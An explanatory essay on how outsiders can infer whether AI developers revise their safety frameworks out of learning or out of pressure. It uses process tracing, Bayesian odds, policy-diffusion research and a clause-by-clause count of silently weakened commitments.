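# Inferring why AI developers change their safety policies

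## Safety frameworks, their revisions and the possible reasons for them

A safety framework is a document describing how an AI developer will assess and limit the risk of its most capable models causing catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of a mass-casualty biological attack or a loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Other large developers now have their own.

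Developers revise their safety frameworks, some of them several times a year. A developer may replace a mistaken rule with a better one, or may change a rule because it has become burdensome to follow. Outsiders usually see only the new text and the developer's explanation, so they have to infer the actual reasons.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the rule that joins them

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. Required safeguards are the protections the developer must have in place once a model has that ability. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises to apply the safeguards if a model crosses the threshold.

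Anthropic has the longest experience with a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The matching safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025.

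A third element, the pause commitment, gave the early RSP its force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

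OpenAI's framework has a similar structure but uses different terms. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories" of capability, including cybersecurity and a combined category for biology and chemistry. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and OpenAI needed stronger safeguards as a result.

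### Developers write, interpret and rewrite their own rules

The developers drafted these commitments themselves, and for the most part they also decide when a model has triggered them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and logging the differences. On its policy page, Anthropic calls the RSP a living document and says it expects further changes.

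Anthropic's threshold for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically shows how much room this leaves. One test is whether the rate of progress has doubled, or whether the company expects it to. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained run it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

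Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The company acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

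On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the technical report for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The words "observe or expect" in the RSP allow for both. This reading of its own rule brought Anthropic unwelcome attention just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so self-interpretation does not always favour the developer. Even so, Anthropic wrote the test, adjusted it twice and judged for itself whether it had been met.

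This freedom has narrowed somewhat because California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. California also requires them to publish a justification for material changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It explained that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. Companies are freest to drop these additional practices.

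### The revisions by date

The table lists the versions that matter for the comparisons to come. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Developer | Date | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | April to July 2026 | 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 July) |
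| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, Beta |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 3.0, followed by 3.1 |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft risk management framework |
| xAI | August 2025 | First full version |
| xAI | June 2026 | Revised version |
| Meta | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework |
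| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |

OpenAI's entry may soon need another line. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced its finding about Astra.

Anthropic made its latest changes without revising its framework. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. A developer can tighten its practice before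 revising its framework, and presumably loosen it the same way, so a list of framework versions is not a complete record of what a company has promised or done.

A version number also doesn't show whether a policy became stricter or looser. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties and brought in outside experts to comment on the company's assessments. The same revision lengthened the interval for one trigger of comprehensive testing from three months to six. It also changed a threshold for autonomous self-copying, which had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, into a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests. And it removed a promise to protect Anthropic's less dangerous models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy on the original model's answers.

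OpenAI's version 2 was also mixed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company advertised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). Others pointed out that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of dangers. Adler was nonetheless "overall happy" to see an update, which OpenAI was not strictly obliged to make.

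Anthropic may have lengthened the testing interval in version 2.0 of its safety policy for one reason and added the research threshold for another, so it is better to explain each change separately.

### Rationale, motive and cause

People who ask why a developer changed a clause may be asking about the stated rationale, the motive or the cause. The stated rationale is the reason the developer gives in public. The motive is what moved the people who made the decision. The cause, as used here, is the factor without which the change would not have happened.

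An imaginary developer, Larkfield, used to give outside testers access to each model before release and now gives it afterwards. Larkfield says it made the change because testers do better work on a finished product. That is true, and it convinced two directors, who voted for the change because of it. But the chief executive proposed the change to meet a launch date, and nobody would have proposed it otherwise, so the launch date is the cause.

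Showing that a company lied is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that it gave way to pressure. The reason it gave may be true but have made no difference to the outcome, and a company that hides an embarrassing motive may have been going to make the same change anyway on its merits. There is also often no single motive when several people must agree to a change, as they must for any change to the RSP.

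Developers sometimes give unflattering reasons for revising their policies. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the ambiguity it had found in its own thresholds. Naming outside pressure makes that explanation easier to believe, but it does not show how much the pressure influenced the change.

News reports tend to give only a sequence of events, which is weaker than any of the three. Constantin's headline places OpenAI's rewrite after a breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the summary beneath places it after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as signs of growing risk. Either event might have been enough to prompt a rewrite, or OpenAI might already have planned one, and the order of events can't show which.

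### Six candidate drivers

Suppose Larkfield also promises in its framework that, before releasing any model above its cyber threshold, it will secure the weights against theft by a well-funded foreign intelligence service. Larkfield then deletes this promise. It could have done so for any of six reasons.

- Learning: a year of mock attacks shows that nearly all the danger comes from ordinary customers who trick the model into helping them, and very little from stolen weights. Larkfield moves its security staff to screening customers.
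- Competition: two rivals release equally capable models without such security. Keeping the promise would delay Larkfield's own release by eight months, and its largest customers have started to leave.
- Political pressure: officials who award government contracts let Larkfield know that they regard self-imposed limits of this kind as obstruction.
- Legal exposure: a new law allows the state to fine a company that breaks its published framework. Larkfield's lawyers advise it to take out every promise it might fail to keep.
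- Technical infeasibility: the security team concludes that no known method would keep such an attacker out, whatever the company spent.
- Imitation: a respected rival publishes a framework with no such promise. Larkfield's policy staff use it as their template, and the sentence disappears with the old layout.

Larkfield deletes the same words under all six explanations, and its policy immediately loses the same protection on paper. Evidence for telling the explanations apart therefore has to come from the timing of the deletion, what Larkfield puts in the sentence's place, what its rivals do, or what its staff later report.

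For most purposes, the six reasons can be grouped into two, learning and pressure. Learning covers any revision that a developer makes because evidence or experience showed the old rule to be mistaken, unworkable or poorly suited to its safety purpose. Pressure, which includes competition, political pressure and legal exposure, covers revisions made because keeping the rule would mean losing market position, money, political favour or legal safety.

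A developer that drops a requirement as infeasible may be responding to either learning or pressure. If nobody could meet the requirement, the developer has learned that its rule was unworkable. If the company could meet it with another year and a great deal of money, "infeasible" means that it considers the delay and expense too great, and the driver is pressure. Real cases can be hard to classify. In defending version 3.0, Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. This is good evidence that a company cannot reach that level alone today, but weaker evidence about less demanding safeguards, which a company might manage if it were willing to wait.

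Imitation is ambiguous for a different reason. Larkfield's staff may have copied the rival because they studied its framework and thought it better, which is second-hand learning. Or they may have long wanted to drop the promise and done so once the rival's example made it safe.

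## Setting out what each explanation predicts

Each of the six explanations for why Larkfield deleted its security promise predicts different events around the deletion. If mock attacks changed the company's view, Larkfield should have a report of those attacks written before the decision. If a launch date was the cause, keeping the promise would have delayed or prevented a launch.

It is best to write these predictions down before looking at the evidence, because people can fit almost any fact to a story they already believe. For example, readers who trust a company will see a long public explanation as candour, while those who don't will see it as careful public relations. Estimating beforehand how often a candid company and an image-conscious one would each publish such an explanation keeps readers from counting it as evidence for whichever side they prefer.

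### What would count as learning

A changed rule does not show that anyone has learned anything. A government may pass a law after a disaster only because voters demand one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland therefore separated policy change from policy learning, which requires policymakers to take in something new (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*).

Another political scientist, Peter May, took up the subject in *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992). *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023), a review of the field, groups May's article with research on how policymakers learn about a policy's instruments, including technical matters and how to carry the policy out. The review distinguishes this from learning new values or beliefs about how to make policy. In *Fostering Policy Learning* (1999), May uses the terms instrumental and social learning.

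Larkfield would be learning instrumentally if it kept its aim of preventing cyberattacks but moved its staff from guarding weights to screening customers. An outsider could look for the experience (the mock attacks), a record of what the staff concluded from it, and a new rule that fits that conclusion.

Social learning is harder to distinguish from pressure. Suppose Larkfield decides that one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals release similar models. This new belief about what the policy can do may be correct, but the evidence for it is the same competition that makes the promise hard to keep. Anthropic's decision in version 3.0 to separate its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry presents this difficulty.

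Political scientists have not found a simple measure of learning. In *The lessons of learning*, Bennett and Howlett (1992) compared several theories that explain policy change by learning, as alternatives to older theories based on conflict. They found that change resulting from experience is hard to measure. Seven years later, May still called policy learning "an elusive concept".

### A table of predictions

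The table below lists what an outsider should expect to see under each explanation. "Both" covers cases where learning and pressure each contributed. Often the company will have doubted a rule for some time and acted on those doubts once the rule became burdensome.

| What to look at | Learning | Pressure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which clauses change | Those that the new evidence concerns, whether cheap or expensive to keep | Those that delay releases, cost the most or create legal risk | Clauses that are both faulty and expensive; faulty but cheap ones wait |
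| In which direction | Whichever way the evidence points, so often some stricter and some looser | Mostly looser or vaguer | Large changes are looser; stricter ones cost little |
| Whether the lost function is replaced | Yes, with something that does the same job and may cost as much | No, or with a vague promise for later | Partly, with something cheaper |
| When the rationale first appears | Before the clause becomes a burden, for example in a test report | With the revision, or once the clause threatens a launch | Early, but the company acts on it only when the clause becomes a burden |
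| Whether unrelated clauses loosen too | No | Yes, if they are also a burden | Some do, and the stated evidence does not explain them |

Whether a change loosens or tightens a policy is weak evidence on its own, because a company may drop a test after learning that it was useless, and pressure from a large customer or a government can make a framework stricter. Timing is better evidence, since a company can't easily backdate a public document. But staff may have had doubts for months without publishing them, so the lack of an early rationale counts only a little against learning. A replacement on paper may also be a case of decoupling, in which a company's practice differs from its written policy.

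Each kind of pressure should produce a different pattern of changes. If competition caused them, they should come after rivals' releases, and Larkfield should be more willing to restore the promise if its rivals adopt it. If legal exposure caused them, "will" should become "may" throughout the document around the time a law takes effect, even in clauses that are very easy to comply with. Political pressure should affect the clauses that officials have complained about. If Larkfield was imitating a rival, its new text should resemble the rival's and appear soon after it.

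### How researchers separated four mechanisms

Political scientists have a similar problem when they study why a law spreads from one government to another. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examines restrictions on smoking and tobacco sales in American cities between 1975 and 2000. When a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, a city can learn from the results, worry less about losing diners to the neighbour, or copy the neighbour to resemble it. Each of these makes the city more likely to adopt the restriction, so the spread of the law alone can't show which of them caused it.

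Shipan and Volden looked for places where the mechanisms would have different effects. A city can learn from distant places, but it loses diners only to nearby ones, and it tends to imitate cities larger than itself. State governments can also coerce cities by passing their own laws or forbidding local ones. Shipan and Volden studied the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people and three kinds of law: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. For each year, they estimated the odds that a city without a particular law would adopt it.

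| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on the odds of adoption when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under such a local law | 49% higher for each 10-point rise in the share |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the law | About three times as high |
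| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, or had barred local ones | 26% lower with a state law; 94% lower with a bar |

All four effects remained when the researchers tested the mechanisms together, but the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, mainly because the learning measure accounted for much of what had looked like imitation. The estimate for learning fell by about a fifth and the estimate for competition by about a quarter, while those for coercion held steady. Someone who tests only their favourite explanation is therefore likely to credit it with the effects of the others.

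Shipan and Volden also used timing to check their explanations. A city that only wants to resemble its neighbour has no reason to wait for results, so imitation should happen quickly or not at all. Learning should last longer because results take time to appear and stay relevant afterwards, and competition should last as long as the neighbours' policies do. When they used measures from two years earlier, the imitation effect dropped by nearly half, while the learning and competition effects dropped by less than a quarter.

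City size mattered too. A city of 50,000 had about 4% lower odds of adopting a law if an equally large neighbour lacked one, but this effect disappeared once both cities had about 147,000 people. Imitation disappeared once a city had about 1.2 million people. Larger cities learned more from others, while coercion by the state affected large and small cities alike.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of learning, which records a city's opportunity to learn rather than whether it did. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health research found them effective. Nobody can repeat this analysis on large AI developers, because there are only a few of them and safety frameworks have no comparable record of success. The timing test is easier to apply. If Larkfield drops its promise three weeks after a respected rival does, it can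 hardly have waited to see how the rival's decision turned out. It may have imitated the rival or responded to competition, and its later behaviour could help to show which.

### Four tests for a single case

With so few cases, the more useful method is process tracing, in which a researcher tests explanations of one event against detailed evidence of how it came about. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, adapted from work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

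The examples below concern the explanation that Larkfield deleted its promise because of the mock attacks.

- A straw-in-the-wind test can neither confirm nor eliminate an explanation. Larkfield's announcement mentions the mock attacks. This slightly favours learning, but a company under pressure would also mention them if it could.
- An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Larkfield must have had results from the mock attacks before it decided. If the attacks began a month after the decision, they can't have caused it. If they came first, the explanation survives, though a launch date may still have been the real cause.
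- A smoking-gun test can confirm an explanation, but failing it does not eliminate the explanation. An internal memo, written before Larkfield had planned any launch that the promise would delay, records the chief executive ordering the deletion because of the results. Most companies that learn something will leave no memo that outsiders ever see, so its absence means little.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Larkfield's board twice refused to delete the promise to meet a launch date. It agreed months after the launch, when the results arrived and no other deadline, law or customer was pressing it. A full recording of the meeting shows that the directors discussed only the results. If the recording instead showed that nobody had mentioned them, it would rule out this explanation.

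Outsiders will rarely get evidence as good as that recording. Collier also warns against treating the four categories rigidly, because the same fact can be a stronger or weaker test depending on what the researcher already knows and the exact wording of the explanation. For example, the hoop test above rules out the explanation that Larkfield learned from these particular attacks, but Larkfield could have learned the same thing from a real break-in.

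A 2019 addendum to Collier's article states, citing work by Sherry Zaks, that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Suppose an email shows the chief executive ordering the deletion to save a launch. The email would be a smoking gun for pressure, but the mock attacks may still have persuaded the directors whose votes the chief executive needed.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would do without the four categories. Evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, they argue, so it is better to estimate the degree directly. The method uses Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, which for two rival explanations takes this form:

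posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how plausible one explanation is compared with the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds measure how plausible it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. To estimate this ratio, the researcher assumes each explanation in turn and considers how surprising the evidence would be.

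The rival explanation has to be specific, because the strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "Larkfield did not learn" is too vague a rival because it covers both fearing a fine and copying a competitor, which would leave different evidence.

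The comparison should allow for mixed motives. For politicians who might have acted from two motives, Fairfield and Charman propose five explanations, ranging from almost entirely one motive, through an equal mixture, to almost entirely the other. To keep the arithmetic short, the example here uses only two explanations, "mainly learning" and "mainly pressure", and starts with even odds. Its probabilities are all invented.

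| Evidence about Larkfield | Probability if mainly learning | Probability if mainly pressure | Likelihood ratio | Odds of learning to pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new version adds strict customer screening | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Two unrelated and expensive clauses also loosen | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 3 to 4 |
| A newspaper quotes an unnamed employee who blames a launch date | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | 3 to 16 |

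The final odds give "mainly pressure" a probability of 16/19, or about 84%. The employee's claim could be false, so the last row gives the probability that an employee would say this to a newspaper, not that the claim is true. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating all testimony this way, because a source's reasons to mislead depend on what happened.

Someone who began by thinking learning four times as likely as pressure would end with odds of 12 to 16 between learning and pressure, or about a 57% chance of pressure. Someone who began by thinking pressure four times as likely as learning would end at about 96%. They would still disagree, but their odds would have changed by the same factor.

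A reader might instead dispute one of the ratios. A company under pressure has good reason to add an attractive replacement, since that makes the deletion easier to defend. If such a company would also add strict screening 60% of the time, the first row's ratio becomes 1, so the replacement doesn't favor either explanation and the final odds are 1 to 16. It would then be useful to find out what the screening costs, since a company under pressure is less likely to replace one expensive measure with another.

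Numbers like these can look more exact than they are. Fairfield and Charman accept that assigning them to qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary, and they think much of the benefit comes from showing where people disagree. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to critics who doubted that the method was worth the trouble, makes a more positive case for it.

Writing the ratios down also makes it harder to overstate weak evidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest calling evidence decisive when it favours one explanation by about 1,000 to 1. The three items about Larkfield together favour pressure by a little over 5 to 1.

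### When several reports share one source

Suppose two more news outlets quote the same Larkfield employee. Multiplying the odds by 1/4 for each new report would be a mistake, because all the reports rely on the same person. It would take the odds from 3 to 16 down to 3 to 256, and raise the probability of pressure from 84% to almost 99%.

The probability of each new item has to account for the evidence already counted. Once one newspaper has published the employee's claim, other outlets may well repeat it, whether or not it is true. If the chance of that is 70% under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 16. The same applies to a company's own account, so five articles that all draw on Larkfield's blog post are little better as evidence than the post alone.

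Shared sources can be hard to spot. Fairfield and Charman describe a researcher who interviews someone in December and then finds a newspaper article from May telling the same story. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the interviewee may have read it. The researcher should be less surprised to find the story in print after hearing it in the interview, and should give the article less weight than if it were the only evidence.

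A second witness adds evidence if they saw events for themselves. If an engineer and a lawyer at Larkfield both say they saw the chief executive's order, their agreement is likely under the pressure explanation, whereas under the learning explanation both would have to be mistaken or dishonest in the same way. It therefore helps to ask how each person came to know what they say before counting the second account.

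### An organisation has many decision makers

All of this treats Larkfield as a single decision-maker. Shipan and Volden treat cities the same way, while noting that "the city" is shorthand for mayors, managers, council members and officials. Differences between individuals matter less in their study of 675 cities, where they are looking for average patterns, than when an outsider is trying to explain one decision by one company.

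Suppose Larkfield's board has seven members and needs four votes to delete the promise. Three directors vote to delete it because of the mock attacks, two vote to delete it because of the launch date, and two vote against. The deletion passes, but it would get only two votes without the mock attacks and only three without the launch date, so it needs both. "Mainly learning" is true if one counts how many directors voted for the deletion for each reason, but learning alone would not have changed the policy.

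The five directors who voted for the deletion had to agree on the new text, but they could have different reasons for wanting it. Larkfield will probably give a public reason that all five can accept, likely the mock attacks. Three of them would sincerely hold that reason, while the other two would accept it because it was convenient.

Accounts from inside the company will then conflict even if everyone is honest. The head of security, who briefed the directors on the mock attacks, remembers a decision about evidence, while the head of sales remembers one about a launch. If an outsider considers only "mainly learning" and "mainly pressure", the two accounts roughly cancel out and the odds barely change. But if the outsider has also considered from the start that the directors were a coalition with different motives, hearing both accounts should make that explanation more probable, because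 such a coalition would make this disagreement likely.

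## Establishing what changed, clause by clause

Learning and pressure should affect different clauses, so anyone trying to tell them apart first needs a complete list of the changes. The developer's announcement can't serve as that list, because the developer may leave out a change for the same reasons an outsider is trying to discover.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a procedure for making such a list. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of them have published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers, containing 710 commitments. Zhu recorded what happened to each commitment and whether the developer had announced any change. The procedure needs no inside information, so a reader can use it on a single revision.

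### Collecting the documents

The first task is to find every version. Zhu checked the developers' framework pages and version histories, then their announcements, then copies in the Internet Archive. Lists compiled by others can help find candidates. For example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve published frameworks. But Zhu never relied on such lists alone, and never took a gap in version numbers as proof that a version was missing.

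The next step is to save each file and compute its hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so anyone can check later that they have the same document.

This precaution matters because developers sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number, so the same number can refer to different rules. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only corrected spelling, links or formatting, but by late March 2025 Meta had made two material changes to its Frontier AI Framework while still calling it version 1.1. Meta narrowed the framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them. It also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model.

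The outsider also needs the developer's account of what changed in each new version. Zhu sorted 19 pairs of consecutive versions by the kind of account provided. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its revisions. Six other revisions had itemised lists, and four had prose accounts, usually an announcement. The remaining four, all by xAI, had no account.

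Finally, a commitment that disappears from a framework may reappear in another document, so Zhu collected companion documents too. One was Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which lists changes across four versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic reports.

### Tracing each commitment to its successor

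The outsider lists the commitments in the older version. Zhu counted a sentence as a commitment if the developer was its subject and it described something the developer must, will, intends to or may do, and left out sentences that only define terms, describe risks or report past tests. A plain present-tense statement such as "we test every model" counts as a full-strength commitment, because companies usually describe standing practices that way.

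For each commitment in the older version, the outsider looks for the passage in the newer version that governs the same thing, which may have been moved, renumbered or reworded. The outsider then searches the newer version for commitments that the older one lacks. Finally, the outsider classifies every commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

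The table shows how Zhu coded five changes, including whether the developer announced them.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later text | Outcome | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Not to release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Meta may release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Weakened | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | To discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Weakened | Partly |
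| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | To continue enabling access for outside researchers and governments | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants it | Weakened | No |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | To keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | None | Removed | No |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | To plan independent audits of its security programme | A general statement about independent reviews, in the compliance framework | Relocated | No |

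The last row shows how much can depend on a coder's judgement. Zhu first coded the audit commitment as "removed", then changed it to "relocated" because the compliance framework describes regular testing and independent review of security controls. That description is much less specific than the old commitment, which covered the kinds of audit Anthropic expected and who would see the findings. Zhu therefore groups relocated commitments with weakened and removed ones when counting how many changed in each direction.

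### Deciding whether a change is material

A new version of a framework can contain hundreds of edits that make no difference to what the developer has to do. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered at least one of six dimensions:

- Scope: which models, capabilities or risks the commitment covers.
- Threshold or trigger: when it applies.
- Actor: who has to carry it out, including any outside party.
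- Strength: how firmly it binds the developer.
- Disclosure: what the developer will reveal, and to whom.
- Consequence: what must happen after a particular result.

Zhu judged the strength of each clause on a four-level scale. From strongest to weakest, the levels are "must", "will" and present-tense statements of practice; "intend to" and "aim to"; "may" and "consider"; and recommendations.

Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update safety cases between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model poses an acceptable risk. Version 2.0 said that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) and revisions to DeepMind's threat models. Version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" in light of monitoring after release. The wording is similar, but DeepMind could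 now leave a safety case unchanged without breaking its policy.

DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case. Version 2.0 set the threshold at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", which Zhu coded as a weakening. The "2x" was arguably only an example, and under Zhu's own rules, dropping an item from a list that follows "e.g." or "such as" changes nothing, whereas a list that follows "including" defines the commitment's scope. But in the same sentence, DeepMind also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" that way. A model with the ability would have met the old threshold before anyone used it, so the revision is material even if the lost number is ignored.

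Coders can also disagree about which old passage corresponds to which new one. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August it wrote that it "may also provide" outside red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these two passages and concludes that no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remained. Zhu treated the August sentence as a separate commitment about disclosure, and traced the red-teaming commitment to another passage, which is less strict about who does the testing. Both readings make the August version weaker, but a careless coder could have recorded the sentence about sharing documents as the new version of the testing commitment, and missed most of what was lost.

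### Deciding whether the developer announced it

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. If so, the change is announced. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or a narrow group that includes it, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft's change from six months to twelve was partly announced because its changelog said the company was "adjusting" the schedule, which could have meant more frequent reviews. If the account identifies neither the commitment nor such a group, the change is silent. Posts that employees write in a personal capacity don't count as the developer's account.

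OpenAI's footnote on distilled models is an example of a silent weakening. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework applies to distilled models and small updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly. In the footnote, OpenAI adds that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log concerns the footnote.

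A separate change also involves fine-tuning. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to find the worst that each model could do. In version 2, it promised to tailor its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. In the sixth item of the change log, OpenAI promises "more detail" on how it brings out a model's full capabilities. Under Zhu's rules this would probably count as partly announced, since readers learn which subject to look at but not that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

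Zhu combines these codes into a silent revision rate, which has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Between the Beta and version 2, OpenAI made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. Its strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%, and its lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. For the 14 partly announced changes, OpenAI told readers roughly where the policy had changed but not how.

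AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compared the same two versions by hand soon after the revision. In the Beta, OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In version 2, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. AI Lab Watch called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old promise, and judged the new framework clearly better overall. Zhu's procedure can't capture either point, because it doesn't record whether a company kept a commitment or how much each change matters.

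### What the twelve comparisons found

| Measure | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that were silent, strict | 64% | 252 of 392 |
| Material changes that were silent, lenient | 30% | 118 of 392 |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 75% | 230 of 306 |
| Weakenings that were silent, strict | 70% | 130 of 187 |
| Strengthenings that were silent, strict | 52% | 28 of 54 |

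These rows cover different sets of changes. Zhu calculated the silent rates from the eight revisions, out of twelve, that came with an account to compare with the text. The other four are xAI's, so the average leaves out the least forthcoming developer. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

A long account can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest, at more than 14,000 words, but its strict rate was 67%. Rates tended to be lower when the developer listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. Prose accounts had a strict rate of 70% and itemised ones 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

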